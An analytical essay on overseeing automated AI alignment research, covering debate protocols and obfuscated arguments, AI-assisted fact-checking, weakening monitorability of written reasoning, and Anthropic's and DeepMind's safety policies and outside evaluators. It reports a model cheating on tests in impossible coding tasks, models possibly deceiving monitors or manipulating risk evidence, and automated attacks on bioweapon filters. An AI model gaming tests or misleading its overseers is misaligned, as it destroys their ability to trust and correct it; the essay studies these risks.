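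*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the mistakes that people, Claude Sonnet and Gemini made on the same safety-related questions. On a scale where 0 means the mistakes were unrelated and 1 means they always coincided, the correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 between people and a model. So using a second company's model adds some independence, but using people adds more. Leike's proposals would answer the objection much better if people remained part of the filter, though that would limit how much work agents could do.

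### When nobody can supervise the work reliably

In a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper, Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research is most dangerous on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, those on which people's judgment is systematically wrong. Many fuzzy tasks are easier to supervise. For example, it is difficult to define what a bus looks like, but anyone can tell whether a photograph contains one, so people can reliably train a model to do the same.

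The paper assumes that the agents are honest. A research program could still fail to find a way to align the next model, but then people would at least know it had failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about a program that produces a convincing but wrong assessment of the next model, so that people release a dangerous system believing it is safe.

They think this is a bigger risk in alignment than in capabilities research, where researchers can usually measure directly whether a model has improved. Alignment researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what happens, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal.

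Scientists in other fields correct bad judgments through repeated testing. For much of the 19th century, physicists believed that light traveled through an invisible "aether", until later experiments and theory led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, a company might discover its mistake only after releasing the model.

Even if every study is sound, people can combine them badly. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model isn't scheming, and each had a 30% chance of missing scheming if the model was scheming. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten missed it is about six in a million. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false theory of how models behave, and would all miss scheming because of it. The chance of all ten being wrong is then at least 5%, more than 8,000 times as high. To simplify the problem, an agent could pick out the few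 most important studies, but people would then have to trust its choice.

The argument doesn't show that agents would be worse at this than people. Human alignment researchers also share theories and make fuzzy judgments, and Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI-generated research could contain more errors. Their evidence about current models mostly concerns cruder failures. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time when a coding task was impossible. That gives some reason to expect trouble on hard tasks, but people can catch this kind of cheating fairly easily. The paper is most persuasive about the lack of safe feedback, because that would remain a problem even if the agents were honest and careful.

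One possible solution is to train agents on related tasks that people can check. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that this would make it good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will mostly learn to predict the results of bad tests. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying such methods on problems that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or on finished research that the model hasn't seen. Researchers could then compare the results with a known answer, as they did in the April experiment. The other possible solution is to improve the supervision itself.

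### Debate and the problem of obfuscated arguments

Google DeepMind's main approach to better supervision is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person decides who wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that proposes a large change to a company's software. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI defends the function step by step, and the second attacks one step, which uses an outside code library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can quickly check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

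A dishonest debater can defeat this method by dividing a false claim into so many difficult pieces that nobody can find the false one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has come up in experiments with debate. Suppose an AI claims that a program with 100 parts is safe, and divides this into 100 claims, one for each part. One part is faulty, but neither debater can tell which. Under the older rules, the opponent has to choose one part to attack. In 99 cases out of 100 it chooses a sound one, so the judge finds nothing wrong and accepts the false claim.

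In prover-estimator debate, the opponent doesn't have to find the fault. One AI, the prover, divides up the claim as before. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each piece is true. The prover must then pick a probability and argue that it is too high or too low. In the example, the debate would go like this:

1. The estimator gives each part a 99% chance of being sound. If the parts were independent, the whole program would have only about a 37% chance of being safe, so the prover's claim is in trouble.
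2. The prover has to attack one of the estimates. It doesn't know which part is faulty, so it picks one at random and argues that 99% is too low.
3. For the 99 sound parts, the estimate is too low by one percentage point. For the faulty part, it is too high by 99 points. On average these errors cancel out, so the prover gains nothing.
4. The estimator wins, although it never found the fault.

The obfuscation now works against the prover, because hiding the fault from everyone also leaves it unable to show that any estimate is wrong.

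The new rules can also reject a true claim. Suppose all 100 parts are sound, but the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being sound. It is off by only one percentage point on each part, so the prover has little to gain by attacking any of them, but the program again looks unsafe. To win, the prover needs an argument that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn, such as a set of overlapping tests in which no single test matters much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such an argument stable. They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power, even if the argument is unstable.

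An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the paper's current authors found and fixed the error. People can correct a theorem this way because they can show exactly which step fails.

This is harder to do with a judgment about how much an experiment on a weaker model reveals about the next model. The theorem treats human judgment as the standard for the narrow questions at the end of a debate. If people tend to get those questions wrong, debate will reproduce their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, who also worked on the prover-estimator paper, say that some of the pieces will still require difficult judgments, and that existing methods can't properly combine pieces whose errors are related, which is the problem with the ten studies. Debate would still be useful if each piece were easier to judge than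 the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

An honest case that a model is safe may also be unstable, since it could depend on many uncertain judgments. The method would then reject it, which is the safer mistake, but a company that wanted to release the model might be tempted to ignore the result. By July 2026, most of the Google DeepMind team's oversight work was experiments with debate, which it hadn't published.

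### What happens when AI helps people check facts

Google DeepMind has published an experiment on a simpler form of help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from realistic conversations, and skilled raters had already established the right answers. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

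The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and people working alone were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone.

They then tested whether the fact-checker could help people with the difficult sentences. Groups averaging about 72 people each saw different parts of its output. Only showing people the search results and quoted evidence, without any reasoning or verdict, significantly improved their accuracy. This raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong.

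Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right. But when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than with no help, because they trusted it too much. The two effects roughly canceled out. Shah and colleagues had warned that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. Showing people two opposing arguments, a simple form of debate, avoided the overtrust but didn't make them more accurate either.

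When people had evidence to help them with the difficult sentences, the combined accuracy was 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since many of these people could have done the task before. In a later round, the combined accuracy was 90.3% when practiced people worked without help. By then, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate than having no help.

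The study suggests that a reviewer of automated research might do better with an agent's raw results and transcripts than with its polished explanation of them, at least until she has formed her own view. But checking a fact is much easier than judging a research program, and the researchers could measure overtrust only because they knew the right answers.

Shi and colleagues followed this in October 2026 with harder tasks, including spotting deceptive models and unsafe plans by AI agents. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. People working alone were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so always choosing correctly between them would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. None of the methods they tried came close to 78.0% on average.

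People did worse with AI help on questions where the AI needed correcting. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people working alone were right 36.7% of the time. When Sonnet suggested up to three possible answers, with reasons for each, they were right only 20.6% of the time. The researchers caution that they didn't design these comparisons to establish cause. Still, the result is discouraging for any plan in which people review an agent's work with the help of a similar agent, because the independence that makes people worth keeping in the process seems easy to lose.

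### If there is less reasoning to read

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, including models' reliance on written reasoning to solve hard problems.

This is a problem for Leike's premise that people will be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher is doing. They could still read its code and papers, but they might not find out why it dropped one experiment and pursued another, and much of the fuzzy judgment is in those choices. Google DeepMind researchers have argued that written reasoning is valuable because models need it for difficult tasks and so can't easily leave out the important parts. That argument applies to fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing anything down.

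Anthropic's search for cheating in August also relied heavily on written reasoning. Without that reasoning, anyone reviewing the disguised plans would have had only the code and a plausible explanation.

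## Which decisions the companies keep for people, and for how long

Anthropic has published detailed rules about who decides whether to train a more capable model, use it inside the company or release it. The rules leave every approval to people and set no date or condition for that to change. But AI is producing more of the evidence those people rely on.

### Who approves a model at Anthropic

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023 and completely rewrote it in February 2026. Under the version that took effect on July 8, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The process goes like this:

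1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write the report.
2. Other employees look for gaps and weak methods. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for training or release can go ahead.
4. They send the report, their decisions and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

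The trust is meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. Its members are independent of management and investors and own no equity, as Anthropic (2026) explained when the economist Ben Bernanke joined in July. The trust and the board don't normally have to approve a Risk Report, but they do when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger from everyone else's. The exception is sensible because a company in a race could use that argument to justify almost anything.

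Since April the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust had not asked for a review of the August 2026 report, and thinks it should at least ask for one next time.

Anthropic doesn't time its Risk Reports to model releases. If it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, it publishes a separate analysis. If it decides that a model it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Automated research happens inside the company, so a model could do alignment research for weeks before outsiders read anything about its risks. Internal audits can also come late. Under its alignment goal, which it has since retired, Anthropic expected to usually allow temporary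 internal use before an audit.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic used to leave its executives less discretion. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. People had to judge whether the safeguards were adequate, but if they judged them inadequate, the policy required a pause.

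The February 2026 rewrite removed that commitment. Anthropic argued that the overall risk depends on every developer. It said that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own.

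It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until it at least matches their efforts to reduce risk.

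Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know enough about other companies to tell whether either situation applies. Neither covers the case of a close competitor with weaker safety measures, which Mowshowitz considers the most likely. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. So a pause is still possible, but it depends much more on the judgment of whoever is in charge at the time.

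In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concludes that the policy is a plan rather than a set of commitments, and that it requires people to trust Anthropic. The company promises a strong argument that its models are safe, but it also decides whether that argument is strong. He thinks a company can always convince itself if the matter is important enough. He also objects that the policy has no check a model must pass before release, and no longer requires Anthropic to maintain the practical ability to pause. He would require the board and the trust to approve any substantial increase in capabilities, and would like technical staff to have some veto power.

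An Anthropic employee defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee argued that the old policy was never as binding as it seemed, since Anthropic could always revise it and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That is true, but a company that has to withdraw a public promise before it can go ahead draws criticism, as Anthropic did in February. It draws less if it only has to use its discretion. Mowshowitz accepts that the new arrangement has one advantage, which is that Risk Reports are more likely to be honest and complete because they can't block a release.

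Anthropic partly agrees with its critic, Mowshowitz, about who should judge safety. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate, possibly through national regulation. Bowman expressed similar hopes for legitimate institutions in *The Checklist*. Mowshowitz concedes that a government with an arbitrary veto over releases could use it as leverage over the companies.

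The dispute continued in October, when the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the lost commitment in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. Another complaint was that Anthropic spends huge amounts of compute on speeding up AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a long reply by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who defended the change as necessary for flexibility and said that Anthropic can do far more to raise the industry's standards if it is at the frontier. On November 18, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety charged Anthropic with racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. Amodei's October argument partly answers this charge, but it leaves open how dangerous the race would have to become before staying at the frontier was no longer worth it.

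### What changes when AI speeds up AI research

Some of Anthropic's rules apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further.

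Doubling here refers to the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both their compute and the efficiency of their algorithms, for a combined gain of 9 times. At twice the pace, they would make two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

In July Anthropic clarified that automation doesn't count under the second test if it only makes up for other obstacles. If AI doubled the pace of research while a shortage of chips halved it, overall progress would look normal and the model would not have crossed the threshold. This is reasonable for Anthropic's purpose of detecting the start of dramatic self-improvement, since the existing trend might continue in this case. But the company in the example would already depend heavily on AI for its research, and people might be losing track of the work even though progress hadn't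 sped up.

Anthropic may be close to the threshold. METR's central estimate in November was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as in an earlier period, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic's test is slightly different because it compares current progress with a period when AI contributed little to research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

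Such disagreements matter because Anthropic decides for itself whether a model is highly capable. It has to obtain a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers would see an almost complete report. They couldn't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and they could publish their criticism if it left out confidential information.

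Even then, the review would normally come after the executives' decision. Anthropic would send the report to the reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and ask for public comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this.

By the time a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to have much stronger security, systematic alignment assessments and AI that searches its development records for problems. It promises to slow down only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors or if they are all careful too. Mowshowitz complains that these measures address theft, misuse and existing bad behavior but not the central danger of automated research, that capabilities could improve too quickly for anyone to respond. Anthropic now takes this danger more seriously in its public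 plans. In the October roadmap, it wrote that speed itself "could become an important risk factor" and said it was working on policy options for controlling the pace of development.

### People decide, but AI supplies more of the evidence

Anthropic warns that once models cross the threshold for automated research, AI systems might do much of the work behind a developer's risk assessments and might also be good at deception. The company therefore recommends very high standards of evidence, including careful analysis of whether AI has manipulated much of the key evidence.

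This is good advice, and it applies to automated alignment research. Suppose agents design the honesty tests for a new model, run them and summarize the results, and the chief executive approves the model based on that summary. A person has made the decision, but the agents have largely determined it. Anthropic recommends this approach to the whole industry, so it doesn't unconditionally commit to following it. It does expect to meet the standard for an earlier stage, which requires a strong argument from developers that their AI systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

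AI already does some of the checking. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment risk assessment. This review may catch errors that people missed, but it is weak evidence about the risk itself, because a misaligned Claude would have a reason to approve the assessment. The policy gives Claude no formal role in the approval.

Anthropic has also automated a safety test that used to depend on outsiders. It runs bug bounties, which pay people to find ways around the filters that keep Claude from helping with biological weapons. In 2026 it compared attacks from the bounties with those of an automated system on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. Anthropic wants to have a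 system by January 2027 that can investigate attacks on its products with little or no human involvement.

Finding ways around a filter is a good task to automate because people can see whether an attack worked. It is harder for them to check whether a model is hiding its goals. People may therefore first hand over the tests whose results are easiest to verify, and be left with the tests where their own judgment is least reliable.

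Anthropic still sets the standard of good behavior itself, in Claude's constitution, but it has relied partly on Claude to find conflicts with it. Anthropic has since retired an alignment goal whose long-term aim was for released models to commit egregious violations only rarely, or only when someone deliberately tricked them. That aim covered only violations "that Claude itself could detect".

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, people give all of these approvals, and Anthropic doesn't say there whether that will change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, so the current division of authority is weak evidence of who will decide in a few years.

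### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's closest equivalent is its Frontier Safety Framework. Shah and Farquhar write that work under the framework drives the company's internal governance of severe risks. The safety team did much of this work when Google DeepMind published the first version in 2024, but the work has since spread to a huge number of teams across Google.

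The second version clarified which security measures and deployment restrictions the company would expect at each level of dangerous capability. It also made Google DeepMind the first company to include a section on misalignment in such a framework. The team considers misalignment distinct from automated AI research, though the two overlap. The distinction makes sense because an AI could speed up research dangerously while doing exactly what its developers asked, and a misaligned model could do harm without speeding up research. Version 3 added harmful manipulation, and version 3.1 added a category for less severe risks, with lighter governance requirements.

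Shah and Farquhar don't identify who gives final approval for a Gemini model or discuss whether AI might ever do so. They do say that their team tries to find approximate measures for difficult concepts, so that people can easily make decisions that previously needed an expert. For instance, the team worked with Epoch AI on a single measure of a model's overall capabilities, intended mainly to show whether AI progress was accelerating. The measure also helps the team choose which models most need a risk assessment.

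This change is modest and probably useful, because experts can't study every model closely. But a model with an unremarkable overall score could still be unusually good at deception, and the experts might look at it too late. Google DeepMind does test separately for some deceptive abilities, including whether models can act without a monitor noticing.

In its 2025 plan, Google DeepMind made human judgment the standard for good oversight. That standard applies to feedback on what an AI does and leaves open who should decide whether to release it. A company could train its models to match people's considered judgments and later argue that, because they match, the models could also make release decisions.

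### Outsiders who can look but not decide

Outside reviewers have had some influence on Anthropic's reports. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR also published an updated review based on the changes it expected Anthropic to make. This was a real correction, but it came more than two months after the report.

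Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's section on misalignment using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But reviewers who see only a company's own report can judge its reasoning much better than they can judge whether it left something out.

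On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team of six from METR access similar to an employee's. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture, but METR can publicly object to the redactions.

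The METR reports published on November 5 were more broadly restricted, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed-up, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. So even with extensive access, METR had to make difficult judgments, many of which the public had to take on trust.

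In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR could not do a bank examiner's job because it has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has.

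The strongest objection is that METR lacks authority. A bank examiner has government authority, while METR is inside Anthropic because the company invited it. METR can't stop a release, but it can disagree publicly, as it did about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold. Readers could not have learned of that disagreement from Anthropic's own conclusion, and making it public makes it harder for the company to go ahead quietly.

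OpenAI made similar arrangements in November with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research. The groups publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The nearest equivalent for Google seems to be a pilot in early 2026, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. METR assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the four participating companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessment covered a single month, so it was much more limited than having evaluators who stay.

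Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who would pay them, what they could see and how to protect their independence. If governments legally required companies to give evaluators access, a company could no longer withdraw that access when it disliked the findings. Someone would still have to decide what happens when the evaluators and the company disagree.
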